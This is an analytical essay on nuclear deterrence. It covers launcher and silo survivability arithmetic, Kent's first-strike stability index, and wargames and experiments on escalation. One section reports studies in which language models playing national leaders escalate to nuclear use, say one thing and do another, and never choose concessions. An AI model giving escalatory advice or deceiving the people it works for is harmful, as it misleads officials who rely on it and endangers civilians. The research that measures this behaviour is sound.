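In an invented example, a country has 100 mobile launchers, and the attacker has a 20 per cent chance of finding each one and a 20 per cent chance of hitting it in time once it is found. The expected share lost is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 per cent, which leaves 96 launchers. Better sensing raises the chance of finding a launcher to 60 per cent, and faster missiles raise the chance of hitting it in time to 80 per cent.

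| Attacker's improvements | Chance of finding | Chance of hitting in time | Launchers left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 0.2 | 96 |
| Better sensing | 0.6 | 0.2 | 88 |
| Faster missiles | 0.2 | 0.8 | 84 |
| Both | 0.6 | 0.8 | 52 |
| Both, against decoys that halve detection | 0.3 | 0.8 | 76 |

A study of sensing alone would find 8 further losses, and a study of missiles alone would find 12. Adding the two results gives 20 further losses, but the true figure is 44, and the difference of 24 is the interaction effect.

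The example also shows why it is hard to say how much of the danger comes from AI. If the better sensing is entirely due to AI, then AI accounts for the loss of 8 launchers when the missiles are slow and 32 when they are fast. Both numbers are correct, and an analyst who reports only one should say which missile speed it applies to.

Multiplying the chance of finding a launcher by the chance of hitting it assumes that the two are independent, meaning that the launchers the attacker finds are no easier or harder to hit than the rest. That may well be false. For example, drones might see the extra 40 launchers that the software finds only briefly, between tunnels, and the chance of hitting each of them might be 30 per cent instead of 80 per cent. The attacker would then destroy 28 launchers rather than 48.

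It matters even more whether each launcher's survival is independent of the others'. If it is, the number of survivors will almost always be between about 40 and 65, and the chance that the attacker destroys all 100 is practically zero. Suppose instead that everything depends on whether the attacker has broken the code that the launchers use to report their positions. There might be a 48 per cent chance that the attacker has broken it and destroys every launcher, and a 52 per cent chance that it hasn't and destroys none. The average number of survivors is still 52, but the attacker has nearly an even chance of disarming its enemy completely.

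### Attacks on missile silos

Lieber and Press (2017), in *The New Era of Counterforce*, argue that nuclear forces everywhere are becoming easier to destroy. Part of their case concerns silos, which don't move, so the attacker's problem is hitting them hard enough. In 1985 a warhead on an American land-based missile had about a 54 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo. If the United States had aimed two warheads at each of 200 silos, the expected number of survivors would have been:

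200 × 0.46² ≈ 42

By 2017 the best American submarine-launched warhead had about an 80 per cent chance of destroying a hardened missile silo, compared with 9 per cent for its 1985 predecessor. The same formula now gives 8 surviving silos.

The result is sensitive to how often missiles malfunction. The 80 per cent figure assumes that about one in five does, but Lieber and Press think modern missiles work more than 90 per cent of the time. At 90 per cent, only 2 silos would survive. Their policy brief, *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, puts the warhead's chance of success at about 90 per cent, presumably because it assumes more reliable missiles.

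Attackers used to have trouble sending more than two warheads at one silo, because a warhead that misses and explodes near the ground throws up a cloud of debris that can destroy later warheads for about 20 minutes. Accurate warheads seldom miss, so an attacker can now add a third, which reduces the expected number of surviving silos to below one.

These formulas assume that warheads fail independently of one another. If every warhead of one type had the same design flaw, the second and third aimed at a silo would fail along with the first, and many more silos would survive.

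Most of this improvement came from better guidance, fuses and navigation. Lieber and Press mention artificial intelligence as one of many products of the computer revolution that help attackers, but they don't calculate its effect separately. Its effect on attacks against silos is probably small, because attackers already know where the silos are.

### The search for North Korean launchers

AI can help more with finding mobile launchers. Lieber and Press made a digital map of North Korea's roads and calculated how much of the network American and allied sensors could see.

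The analysis starts with radar satellites, which can detect moving trucks at night and through cloud. If the allies shared all their military satellites, the gap between useful passes could be as short as 24 minutes. A launcher crew could still drive from one shelter to another in that time, but it would have to know the satellites' orbits precisely.

Four drones circling 80 kilometres outside the country could watch 54 per cent of its roads continuously, with mountains hiding much of the rest. Four stealthy drones inside the country could reach and identify vehicles on 84 per cent of the roads within five minutes. Together, the two groups would cover 97 per cent.

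Here too, the two groups' blind spots are not independent. If they were, both groups would miss about 7 per cent of the roads (0.46 × 0.16). Both miss only 3 per cent, because the drones inside the country tend to cover the roads the others can't see.

But seeing a road is much easier than destroying every launcher on it. The 84 per cent figure assumes that another sensor has already detected a suspicious vehicle and that the drones have survived North Korea's air defences. The percentages also don't allow for mistakes in telling a launcher from an ordinary truck or a decoy, which would be the job of image-recognition software.

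Ludvik (2017), in *Article Review 88*, notes that Lieber and Press admit in a footnote that their results don't directly apply to much larger countries such as Russia and China. China is about 80 times the size of North Korea. He also points out that their evidence that submarines are vulnerable comes from the Cold War, when the United States sometimes trailed every Soviet missile submarine on patrol, so it doesn't show that submarines are vulnerable now. Snyder, Pelopidas and colleagues (2019), in *New Era or New Error?*, argue that Lieber and Press offer no technically valid basis for applying their claim to American submarines.

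Lieber and Press expect countermeasures to fall short, partly because the countries trying to find nuclear forces are usually richer than those hiding them, and partly because fixing one weakness often makes another worse. For example, a launcher crew that stays off the radio is harder to find but easier to cut off from its commanders. They add that the Soviet Union took more than a decade to counter American submarine tracking. But the Soviet case also supports the opposing view, since the Soviet navy did eventually move its submarines into protected waters near home.

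### China's uncertain retaliation

China is a useful test of how much the survival of nuclear forces matters. In *Living with Uncertainty*, the Chinese scholar Wu (2020) used a simplified model of a nuclear exchange to estimate whether China could have retaliated against the Soviet Union in 1984 and the United States in 2000 and 2010. He found that China's ability to retaliate was "far from assured" in all three cases.

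Neither the Soviet Union nor the United States attacked China in those years. Wu infers that China's standard for effective deterrence is very low, so it doesn't need to be certain of retaliating. This makes sense if an attacker that would probably destroy every missile still fears losing a city to one it missed. But the absence of an attack is weak evidence for this, because the two countries may not have wanted to attack China anyway.

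The model's last date is 2010, before modern AI and much of China's recent nuclear build-up. These changes have opposite effects on whether China's forces would survive an attack, and Wu's three cases can't show which effect is larger.

Wu later combined an analysis of survivability with a study of China's command system in *Assessing China-U.S. Inadvertent Nuclear Escalation* (Wu, 2021). He judged that a major conventional war between China and the United States would be extremely unlikely to turn nuclear inadvertently, provided both sides took precautions and showed restraint. Johnson reached nearly the opposite conclusion about AI-enabled weapons. Wu's confidence can't rest on assured Chinese retaliation, since he had found, using his own model, that China did not have it.

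### From survivors to stability

Glenn Kent, a retired Air Force general at RAND, wanted to measure stability rather than survival. He recalls in his memoir, *Thinking About America's Defense* (2008), that Cold War planners usually compared what Moscow would lose by striking first with what it would lose by remaining at peace. Kent thought a leader in a crisis might instead compare striking first with being struck first. This comparison applies Schelling's idea of reciprocal fear to actual forces.

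The index that Kent and his colleague David Thaler presented in RAND's *First-Strike Stability* begins with the cost of a nuclear war to each side:

*C* = *D*(own) + λ(1 − *D*(other))

*D* is the share of what a country values, including its people, industry and leadership, that the war destroys. The second term is there because a government also counts it as a cost if its enemy escapes damage. Kent set λ at 0.3, assuming that governments care more about protecting themselves than about hurting the enemy. If each side loses 70 per cent of what it values, the cost to each is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.79.

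The modeller calculates this cost for each country twice, once if it strikes first (*C*₁) and once if it strikes second (*C*₂). Then:

index = (*C*₁ ÷ *C*₂ for the United States) × (*C*₁ ÷ *C*₂ for the Soviet Union)

If striking first doesn't reduce either side's cost, both ratios are 1, and so is the index. If either side can avoid all cost by striking first, the index is 0. Kent used the index mainly to compare possible forces, since a value such as 0.6 has no obvious meaning by itself.

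### Why more survivors need not mean more stability

A country can make its own missiles safer and still make war more tempting. In another invented example, countries A and B start out equal. Each would lose 80 per cent of what it values if the other struck first, and 70 per cent if it struck first itself. The cost of striking first is 0.76 and the cost of striking second is 0.89, so:

(0.76 ÷ 0.89)² ≈ 0.73

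Now A builds missiles that are better hidden and, with help from launcher-finding software, can destroy most of B's force. More of A's missiles survive an attack, so B would lose 80 per cent even if it struck first. But A would now lose only 30 per cent if it struck first. The new index is:

(0.36 ÷ 0.86) × (0.86 ÷ 1.01) ≈ 0.36

The index has halved even though A has more surviving forces and B has less reason to attack deliberately. The choice of λ hardly affects this result, since the index also falls by about half if λ is 0 or 1.

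If the attacker has missile defences, warheads that survive a first strike may still be unable to reach their targets. In one of Kent's illustrative cases, each superpower could shoot down 3,800 warheads. After a Soviet first strike, 3,800 American warheads would survive, and Soviet defences would stop all of them. If the United States struck first, 3,200 Soviet warheads would get through American defences. The Soviet Union could therefore avoid missile damage only by attacking first, which would be dangerous for both countries in a crisis. *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses* (Kent and Thaler, 1990) found that nationwide defences against a superpower generally erode stability, though some level of defence against accidental launches and attacks by other countries might be safe.

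Arms reductions can also lower the index. Kent, DeValk and Thaler (1988), in *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability*, found that the types of weapon and how countries deploy them matter more than the total. For instance, scrapping submarines without keeping a larger share of the rest at sea would remove some of the weapons most likely to survive. Kent also found that some cheating on arms control treaties would be stabilising, because an enemy can't target missiles it can't locate, but he and his colleagues decided not to emphasise this.

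Kent also recommended that leaders put more submarines to sea and move mobile missiles out of their garrisons early in a crisis. Raising alert levels can mean scattering missiles, which helps them survive, or getting ready to fire within minutes, which leaves less time to catch a false alarm. The recommendation seems to contradict the common view that raising alert levels is dangerous only if these two steps are treated as one. The index measures how much scattering helps forces survive, but it doesn't measure the danger of being ready to fire quickly or how frightening the scattering might look to the other side.

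Kent's index is high when one country has an excellent missile defence and the other has none. Neither has a reason to rush to strike first, because the defended country is safe and the undefended one suffers badly whoever goes first. But the undefended country has no deterrent left, so its enemy could attack whenever it liked. The index measures the pressure to strike first in a crisis and was never meant to show whether a country is safe from a deliberate attack.

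### Whether AI could end secure retaliation

Few public calculations of force survival seem to treat AI as a separate input. A related simulation, Allison and Herzog's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025), models a race between states that hide new nuclear weapons programmes and outsiders who try to detect them. Its results depend partly on the ceiling on growth that the modellers chose. A higher ceiling makes growth level off later and raises the extreme risks towards the end of the simulated decade. A model of launchers and sensors would probably have the same weakness, because nobody knows where AI's progress will level off.

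Much of the recent debate therefore relies on argument rather than simulation. In *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?*, Winter-Levy and Lalwani (2025) examine whether AI could enable a state to destroy a rival's ability to retaliate. Rodriguez, who interviewed them for the podcast of the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, lists three ways it might: helping an attacker find and destroy all of a rival's forces at once, disabling the rival's command networks, or improving missile defences. Winter-Levy and Lalwani doubt that AI will soon make a disarming strike reliable.

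Arithmetic supports their doubts about the first route. An attacker who wants a 90 per cent chance of destroying all 100 launchers, with each launcher's fate independent of the others, needs this chance of destroying each one:

0.9^(1/100) ≈ 0.999

In the earlier example, better sensors and faster missiles together gave a probability of only 0.48. Even a very large improvement in finding launchers would leave the attacker far below 0.999 if its missiles still arrived late one time in five.

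The other two routes make the attacker's task easier. If 52 launchers survive with one warhead each, and missile defences stop half the warheads, 26 get through. If there is also a 50 per cent chance that the order to retaliate never reaches the launchers, the average drops to 13. That average is misleading because one successful attack on the command network could keep the order from all 52 launchers at once. Such an attack resembles the broken code in the earlier example, and is probably the better reason to worry about AI.

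Winter-Levy and Lalwani think AI could greatly increase nuclear danger even if deterrence survives. In their view, it could lead to arms races and shorten decision times, and governments that fear for their command systems could cut the number of steps needed to launch.

Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a large lead in AI could undermine the near-certainty of retaliation on which mutual deterrence depends. *Superintelligence Strategy* makes a similar claim about superintelligence. Goldstein and Salib (2025) ask in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* whether artificial general intelligence would break the system that has kept the superpowers from total war.

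The two sides disagree less than it seems, because Pimpale's warning depends on one country having a large lead in AI. If both countries have similar AI, the defender can use it to design decoys and protect its networks. Bracken's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (FPRI, 2020) describes mobile missiles and the hunt for them as evolving together. As Lonergan explains, Geist argues that AI may improve deception, which could even help deterrence hold. In the table of 100 launchers, decoys saved 24, more than half of the extra losses caused by better sensing and faster missiles.

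If one country is years ahead, its rival may have no good way to respond, or may not know that it needs to. Lieber and Press, writing about concealment in general, argue that a hidden force can become completely vulnerable almost overnight if the enemy learns how to find it, and that its owner may not notice. But the leading country would still have to build the sensors, missiles and interceptors, and its rival would probably see some of them.

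### What the models leave out

Leaders act on their beliefs about what an attack would do, and those beliefs may differ greatly from a model's result. An analyst can calculate Kent's index using each side's beliefs instead of the true figures, but first has to find out what those beliefs are.

RAND researchers knew that damage calculations left out much of human behavior. In *Studying First-Strike Stability with Knowledge-Based Models of Human Decisionmaking* (1989), Davis tried to model the decision-makers, because leaders in a severe crisis may act out of desperation or fatalism. Kent thought stress, bad information and misjudged intentions could not be quantified, so he separated crisis stability, which includes them, from first-strike stability, which depends on the forces, and calculated only first-strike stability.

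Organisations also fail to do what a model assumes. One of Lieber and Press's most alarming results depends on the United States quickly replacing missiles that fail during launch. With that ability, two warheads per target would be expected to destroy all 200 silos. American crews have had the equipment to retarget missiles within minutes since the 1990s on land and the early 2000s at sea, but Lieber and Press don't know whether American war plans make full use of it. The defenders could make mistakes too, such as leaving their launchers in garrison because nobody dared to order them out.

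The largest omission from these calculations is why a state would attack. Ludvik points out that no past crisis between a small nuclear power and an enemy capable of a first strike ended in a disarming attack, although stronger countries sometimes considered one. He attributes this mainly to the weaker side's conventional forces, but also to alliances, norms and geography.

The fear of killing civilians may restrain leaders less than it used to. Lieber and Press used Defense Department software to model two attacks on five hardened sites in North Korea. Ten 455-kiloton warheads would kill millions of people across the Korean peninsula. Twenty 0.3-kiloton bombs, exploding high enough to produce little fallout, would also probably destroy the sites. If the sites were outside cities, the bombs would kill a number of people comparable to conventional operations. A leader who had held back to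 avoid civilian deaths would then find an attack easier to order, even if just as many North Korean missiles survived.

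## Wargames and experiments on escalation

Wargames and experiments are the main way to study the fear, bad information and misjudged intentions that Kent's index left out. Researchers put people, or lately AI models, into an invented crisis and record what they decide.

This research covers two questions that are easily confused. The first is how people behave when AI is present, for example when a rival has it or when warning software advises them. The second is how AI models behave when they play national leaders. The results on AI players are more dramatic, but they matter mainly because officials may come to rely on such models for advice.

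### Three kinds of study

In an exploratory wargame, a group of experts plays through a crisis, often only once, and the organisers look for things they hadn't expected. CNAS's *Proliferated Drones* describes one that explored how various actors might use drones and whether they would use them differently from ordinary aircraft. Such a game can show that a chain of events is plausible, but not what caused it.

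*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong et al., 2020) describes an early wargame involving AI, run by RAND. The players managed a future crisis in East Asia in which both sides had many autonomous systems. The speed of those systems led to inadvertent escalation, and players also signaled resolve by changing how much autonomy their machines had. There was no matching game in which people controlled everything, so nobody can tell whether the crisis would have escalated without the autonomous systems.

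In a repeated experimental wargame, the organisers run the same crisis with several teams but change one detail for some of them, chosen at random. If the two groups behave differently, the detail is probably the reason, and notes of their discussions may show why it mattered.

Survey experiments also change one detail at random, but each person reads a short description alone and usually picks a response from a list. Surveys are cheap enough to run with hundreds or thousands of people, so researchers can measure an effect more precisely, but they learn much less about how a group would debate and reach a decision.

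### Losing a drone or losing a crew

*Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) combined a wargame with an experiment. In seven teams, 28 people with military experience played American military planners. Each team had 30 minutes to respond after a hostile country shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft in an ally's airspace. Four teams heard that the aircraft was a drone, and three heard that it had a crew of four, all of whom died.

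None of the four teams that lost a drone recommended a military strike, and all three that lost a crew did. The split is unlikely to be luck, even with only seven teams. If the type of aircraft made no difference and three teams were going to recommend a strike anyway, the chance that they would be the three that lost a crew is 1 in 35, or about 3 per cent.

The discussions suggest some reasons. Players who had lost a drone joked about sending the enemy a bill, while an army colonel whose team had lost a crew said "The gloves are off." But most of the talk was about America's reputation and how to prevent another attack. Even the teams that lost drones wanted to respond, for example by sending fighter escorts with the next flight.

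In the survey experiment, 158 American military officers chose from five responses, ranging from no action to an airstrike. On average, they also chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft. This was true even when the pilot survived, so deaths can't fully explain the difference.

The drones in these studies had remote pilots, so the results concern the absence of a crew rather than AI. They also cover only the response to a shootdown. In another of Lin-Greenberg's wargames, players were more willing to shoot down a rival's drones than its crewed aircraft. This supports Altmann and Sauer's worry that uncrewed aircraft will make incidents more frequent.

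### Cyber threats to nuclear command

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports a much larger wargame, with 580 players in 115 teams. It tested what happens when a government can disable its rival's nuclear command system, or fears that its rival can do the same to it. Each team acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed country in a territorial dispute with an equally strong neighbour. In the first, milder scenario, the neighbour stirred up an uprising and seized a border region. In the second, it invaded, mobilised its nuclear forces and considered using them first.

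The researchers randomly gave some teams a cyber exploit that could cut off the rival's ability to launch. They told other teams that the rival had such an exploit against them. A third group got both the exploit and the warning, and a control group got neither.

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second, 9 per cent did:

| | Rival can't disable the team's command system | Rival can disable it |
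|---|---|---|
| Team has no exploit | 0% | 0% |
| Team has an exploit | 21% | 11% |

Having a vulnerable command system mostly made players cautious, partly because they doubted that their own weapons would work. Many theorists would have expected these teams to panic and launch early. The teams with an exploit were more dangerous. In the second scenario, almost 90 per cent of them put their nuclear forces on alert, and most used the exploit.

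Players were strikingly confident in the exploit and tended to play down the vulnerability, although the handouts described both in nearly identical terms, with the same warnings about uncertainty. Just over 30 per cent of the teams without an exploit still wrote one into their plans for the second scenario.

The table also shows an interaction effect. A vulnerability alone did not change nuclear use, and an exploit alone raised it by 21 percentage points. If the effects were additive, 21 per cent of teams with both would have used nuclear weapons, but only 11 per cent did. Each group had fewer than 30 teams, however, so this gap amounts to about three teams.

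The players themselves created a more important combination. Of the 43 teams that planned attacks on the rival's nuclear forces in the second scenario, 20 relied on the exploit, 19 paired it with other attacks, such as air strikes, and only four did not use it. Separate studies of cyberweapons and aircraft would have examined whether the exploit worked and how many missiles an air strike could destroy, but they probably would not have shown that a temporary cyber advantage makes an air strike look safe enough to try. The researchers would have had to vary the air force as well to measure how much the two add to each other.

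The game wasn't about AI, but to protect their ability to retaliate, some teams gave launch authority to lower commanders or planned to let machines launch without a human decision. Some wanted to tell the enemy about this as a deterrent, and they may have been right that the enemy would take it seriously. Payne, whose own study appears below, cites survey experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) in which nuclear threats backed by automated systems could be more credible because people had less control over them. Giving up control in this way could therefore reduce the risk of a deliberate attack while increasing the risk of an accidental one.

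### People facing a rival with AI

*Algorithmic Stability*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, tested the effect of a rival's AI more directly. In early 2023, CSIS held two games with 29 players who each had at least ten years of national security experience. The players represented a nuclear-armed country whose ally was in a dispute with another nuclear power. One group knew how capable the rival's AI was, and the other didn't.

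In the opening round, the two groups' responses showed no statistically significant difference. Over 60 per cent of the players in each group combined several kinds of pressure, such as diplomacy and economic measures. CSIS concluded that these results go against the view that AI is inherently escalatory.

That conclusion doesn't follow, because the game only compared known AI with unknown AI. Testing whether AI causes escalation requires a group whose rival has none. With 29 players, the game could also have missed a large effect. If 3 of 15 players in one group and 7 of 14 in the other had chosen a military response, the difference would not have been statistically significant by the usual standard.

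The players' discussions are more useful than the test. Players wanted more surveillance of the rival but worried that the rival's software might classify the extra aircraft as preparation for an attack. Those who didn't know what the rival's AI could do tried harder to talk to the rival's government.

### Automation bias

Experiments on automation bias study how people decide whether to believe a machine. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, with advice from either a person or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to trust it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most.

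The researchers couldn't randomly assign how much people knew about AI, so people who know a little may differ from the others in some other way, and a short course on AI might not make officers more gullible. The participants were also ordinary adults whose mistakes had no serious consequences, unlike those of an officer in a warning centre. People may become more wary of algorithms as the stakes rise.

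Other experiments suggest that training and incentives can reduce automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated aids. In a follow-up to their work on monitoring tasks, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people made fewer of these errors when they had to answer for their accuracy or overall performance. Horowitz also cites Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), who let trainees see an automated aid fail occasionally. Those trainees later checked its advice more carefully. An armed force could do the same by including false alarms in its exercises, although the pressure of a real alarm would be harder to reproduce.

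These studies show that people sometimes trust machines too much, but they can't show how often an officer would do so during a nuclear alert. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* calls for more experimental wargames on how AI influences people making hard decisions. Such wargames are scarce, as most of the recent work has had the AI play the leader instead.

### Language models as national leaders

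Rivera and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, had language models run invented countries. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly and unpredictably. Some started arms races, which in rare cases ended in the use of nuclear weapons.

Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared language models with 214 national security experts in the same simulated crisis between the United States and China, which included no nuclear options. The models and the experts broadly agreed, but the models could be more aggressive and were significantly affected by changes to the scenario. Later writers have sometimes dropped the "could be", which makes the finding sound more general than it was.

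Both studies used models that are now old. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested three newer ones: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. They played 21 games as the leaders of two nuclear superpowers. On each turn, both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. They also announced what they intended to do, but could then do something else.

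At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games. In 76 per cent of games the models reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. They never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when they were losing. After a nuclear threat or attack, the opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

All-out nuclear war happened three times in the wargames, but only one model, Gemini, deliberately chose it, and only once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action, and a rule that simulated accidents raised it to the maximum.

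Deadlines seemed to matter a lot. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. It lost all its open-ended games against other models and won 75 per cent of those with a deadline. However, the deadlines came with different scenarios, such as a regime fighting for survival, and Payne accepts that the study can't fully separate the effects of the two.

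The instructions may also explain some of what looks like personality. Payne calls Gemini "The Madman" because it treated unpredictability as a strategy, but the briefing described one of the two leaders as unpredictable. One remark meant to illustrate Gemini's style comes from a game Claude played against itself, according to the footnote. The briefing can't be the whole explanation, since GPT-5.2 never used unpredictability as a strategy.

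A commentary in War on the Rocks objected that people had drawn sweeping and opposite conclusions from the study. One was that AI in military decision systems will necessarily create dangerous new routes to escalation. The games can't establish that, because they included no human leader to accept or reject the models' advice.

### How much depends on the question

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models about 151 situations written by experts, 76 of them on escalation. They varied which country the model was advising, shuffled the options and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers.

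All eight models chose nuclear use in under 2 per cent of their answers on escalation. They chose nuclear threats much more often, in 8 to 22 per cent of answers depending on the model. This seems to contradict Payne's 95 per cent, but part of the gap comes from counting answers in one study and whole games in the other. Payne's games lasted 329 turns in total, with two players choosing on each turn, so an average game contained about 31 decisions. If every decision had an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, the share of games with at least one use would be:

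1 − 0.98³¹ ≈ 0.47

Even a 2 per cent rate would produce nuclear use in nearly half the games. The rest of the gap is probably because a model in these games could face an opponent that kept escalating while it moved closer to defeat.

The models' answers also varied between runs. All five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. On 24 per cent, a model chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some runs and something milder in others. An official who asked a question only once would not see this variation.

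The models' choices depended more on which country they were advising than on whether the prompt included sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike. On average, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Adding the sentences raised the rate by at most 8 percentage points. Jensen and colleagues don't call the difference between countries a bias, because some countries do have doctrines that threaten early nuclear use. When advising China, the models sometimes mentioned its no-first-use policy.

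The language of a prompt can also affect whether a model escalates. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a country that could destroy a rival with no risk of retaliation. When the country was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of runs in English and in none in Japanese. Adding an instruction to write all its analysis in English raised the 40 per cent rate to 93 per cent, while an instruction to write it all in Japanese gave 37 per cent. Five of the other models launched most of the time in every language.

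GPT-5.2 took part in all three of these studies, so its results are a good test of whether a model has a fixed attitude to nuclear weapons. It launched in at least 93 per cent of runs in every version of Touchent's game. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 64 per cent of its games in Payne's study, and chose nuclear use in under 2 per cent of its answers in Jensen and colleagues' study. Touchent presented the decision to the model as a move in an academic game, told it that its leaders expected it to win, and didn't mention civilians. If GPT-5.2 looks like a hawk or a dove in one of these studies, that is mostly because of how the study was set up.

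### Objections and replies

The most obvious objection to the human studies is that the players are not presidents. Lin-Greenberg replies that military planners prepare the options that presidents choose from, and that researchers disagree about how much elites behave differently from other people. This is a fair defence of a game about planners, but a weaker one of the game run by Schneider and colleagues, whose players included students and people from private industry acting as a national cabinet.

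Nobody dies in a game, which may make players bolder. Schelling, who helped to organise government wargames, thought players became so absorbed that the crisis began to seem real or at least possible. Random assignment is a better answer to the problem, because if the lack of real stakes makes every team bolder by the same amount, the difference between the groups is still correct. But the effect may differ between the groups. Invented deaths presumably cause less anger than real ones, so Lin-Greenberg's games may understate how much the loss of a crew matters.

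I think the hardest objection to answer is that designers decide what can happen. CSIS had the rival escalate in every round, whatever the players did. Schneider and colleagues gave their teams an exploit far more powerful than a real one is likely to be, to test whether even an extreme cyber threat would change behaviour. That was a sensible choice, but it means the results describe a worst case.

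Researchers can check whether their list of options distorts the answers by adding "None of the above", as Jensen and colleagues did when they repeated some questions. The models chose it in 19 per cent of answers on escalation and 39 per cent of other answers. Many of the alternatives they proposed combined the listed options or attached conditions to them, and only one had a nuclear element. The original list had therefore oversimplified some answers, but it hadn't hidden many calls for nuclear war.

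### Why a game can't give the probability of war

Lin-Greenberg writes that wargames can show an action is plausible but can't predict a real crisis. One reason is that the games start with a crisis. The yearly chance of nuclear war depends on both how often such crises happen and how they end, and a game that begins with an invasion can't show how often countries invade each other.

The rate of nuclear use within a game also depends on the game's design. In the second scenario of the cyber game, 9 per cent of teams used nuclear weapons, but that figure depends on how many teams received each handout. It would have been about 21 per cent if every team had been given an exploit and no vulnerability, and zero if no team had been given an exploit. Similarly, two of the three all-out nuclear wars in Payne's study happened because of an accident rule whose odds the designer chose.

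The difference between groups is more informative than the overall rate. Schneider and colleagues have good evidence that having a reliable way to disable an enemy's nuclear command makes people more aggressive. To estimate the probability of war from this, an analyst would also need to know how often a government in a crisis has such a weapon, or wrongly believes that it does.

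## How analysts combine domain studies into an overall judgment

Wargames show what people decide, missile simulations show speed and heat, and launcher calculations show how many launchers survive, so analysts cannot simply add the results together. Bracken warns that large organisations tend to divide a problem and assume somebody will put the pieces back together, although this takes deliberate effort.

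Analysts combine domain studies into an overall judgment in four main ways. They ask the same questions about every technology, look for one variable that many effects depend on, build a scenario in which the systems act together, or feed expert estimates into a probability model.

### The same questions for every technology

Favaro (2021), in *Weapons of Mass Distortion*, used a method RAND developed for comparing transport technologies. Experts from several fields answered 14 questions about each of ten technologies, including drone swarms, hypersonic missiles and AI for surveillance. They scored each technology's effects on a crisis, such as whether it would help with a disarming first strike, and obstacles such as cost, law and technical difficulty. A machine-learning program then sorted the technologies into four groups with similar scores. Favaro named the groups after what the technologies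 do in a crisis: distort information, compress the time for decisions, thwart a nuclear attack, or illuminate what is happening. The experts worried most about the distorting group, which includes deepfakes and satellite spoofing.

A common scale lets a government compare a deepfake with a missile, which separate case studies don't allow. But Favaro acknowledges that the study took a British point of view, did not cover countermeasures or how easily adversaries could adopt each technology, and may reflect some hype among the experts.

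Scoring one technology at a time also misses the effects of technologies in combination. Ten technologies make 45 pairs, none of which is scored. In the earlier example with 100 launchers, more than half the losses from better sensing and faster missiles came from combining the two.

Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, looked for both stabilizing and destabilizing effects. Small satellites are the clearest example among their five technologies. Large numbers of them could help an attacker track missile launchers, but they could also make early warning harder for an enemy to knock out by replacing the few big satellites that now provide it.

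Comparing case studies is a looser version of this method. Johnson's *Artificial intelligence and the future of warfare* (2021) has chapters on hunting for nuclear weapons, swarms and hypersonic weapons, cyber security, and delegating strategic decisions to machines. Readers can look for pathways that recur across such cases. One candidate is the fear of losing nuclear weapons before using them, which also appears in Johnson's *AI, Drone Swarming, and Escalation Risks in Future Warfare* (2020). A recurring pathway may be important, or the author may have carried it from one case to the next.

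### One variable behind many effects

Horowitz focuses on trust, specifically the gap between how well people think a technology works and how well it actually works. In his three-period model, people are first overconfident in the technology, then too distrustful of it, and finally calibrated, meaning their trust matches its performance.

Stability is most at risk during a period of overconfidence, partly because armed forces that overrate their surveillance may take chances in a crisis. Soldiers can also strongly distrust a technology without good reason. About a decade ago, surveys suggested that soldiers who called for air support preferred crewed aircraft to drones with identical capabilities.

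The sequence can go wrong if an accident turns people against a technology they had begun to understand. A little undue distrust may still be useful in a warning centre, where it encourages officers to check. Horowitz thinks accidents are less likely if AI improves very quickly, because it will be more reliable, or very slowly, because nobody will deploy it. The worst case is progress in between, which produces software that generals want to use but that does not work reliably.

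His other main variable is a state's confidence in its second strike, since a confident state has less reason to take risks with AI.

In a hypothetical example, two countries, one secure and one insecure, are considering whether to automate part of their launch systems so that they could retaliate even if an attack killed their leaders. Automation would raise the secure country's chance of retaliating from 95 to 97 per cent, and the insecure country's from 40 to 70 per cent. Both governments will accept a yearly accident risk of 1 in 10,000 for each percentage point they gain, so the secure country's limit is 2 in 10,000 and the insecure country's is 30 in 10,000. The true risk is 20 in 10,000.

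| Period | Risk the leaders believe in | Secure country | Insecure country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence | 1 in 10,000 | automates | automates |
| Undue distrust | 100 in 10,000 | refuses | refuses |
| Calibration | 20 in 10,000 | refuses | automates |

Understanding the limits of automation protects a country only if it is confident that its missiles would survive an attack. An insecure country automates its launches even though it understands the danger. Horowitz recommends teaching officers about the limits of software, which would not change that country's decision, but making its missiles harder to destroy might. Horowitz also expects insecure countries to be less willing to sign an agreement that keeps humans in control of launches.

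### A test of the second-strike argument

China is a good test of whether doubt about a second strike leads to risky automation, because in Wu's model its ability to retaliate was far from assured in 1984, 2000 and 2010. Yet China has usually kept its warheads apart from its launchers in peacetime, which is about as far from automatic retaliation as a nuclear power can get. The Soviet Union developed Perimeter even though it had thousands of warheads.

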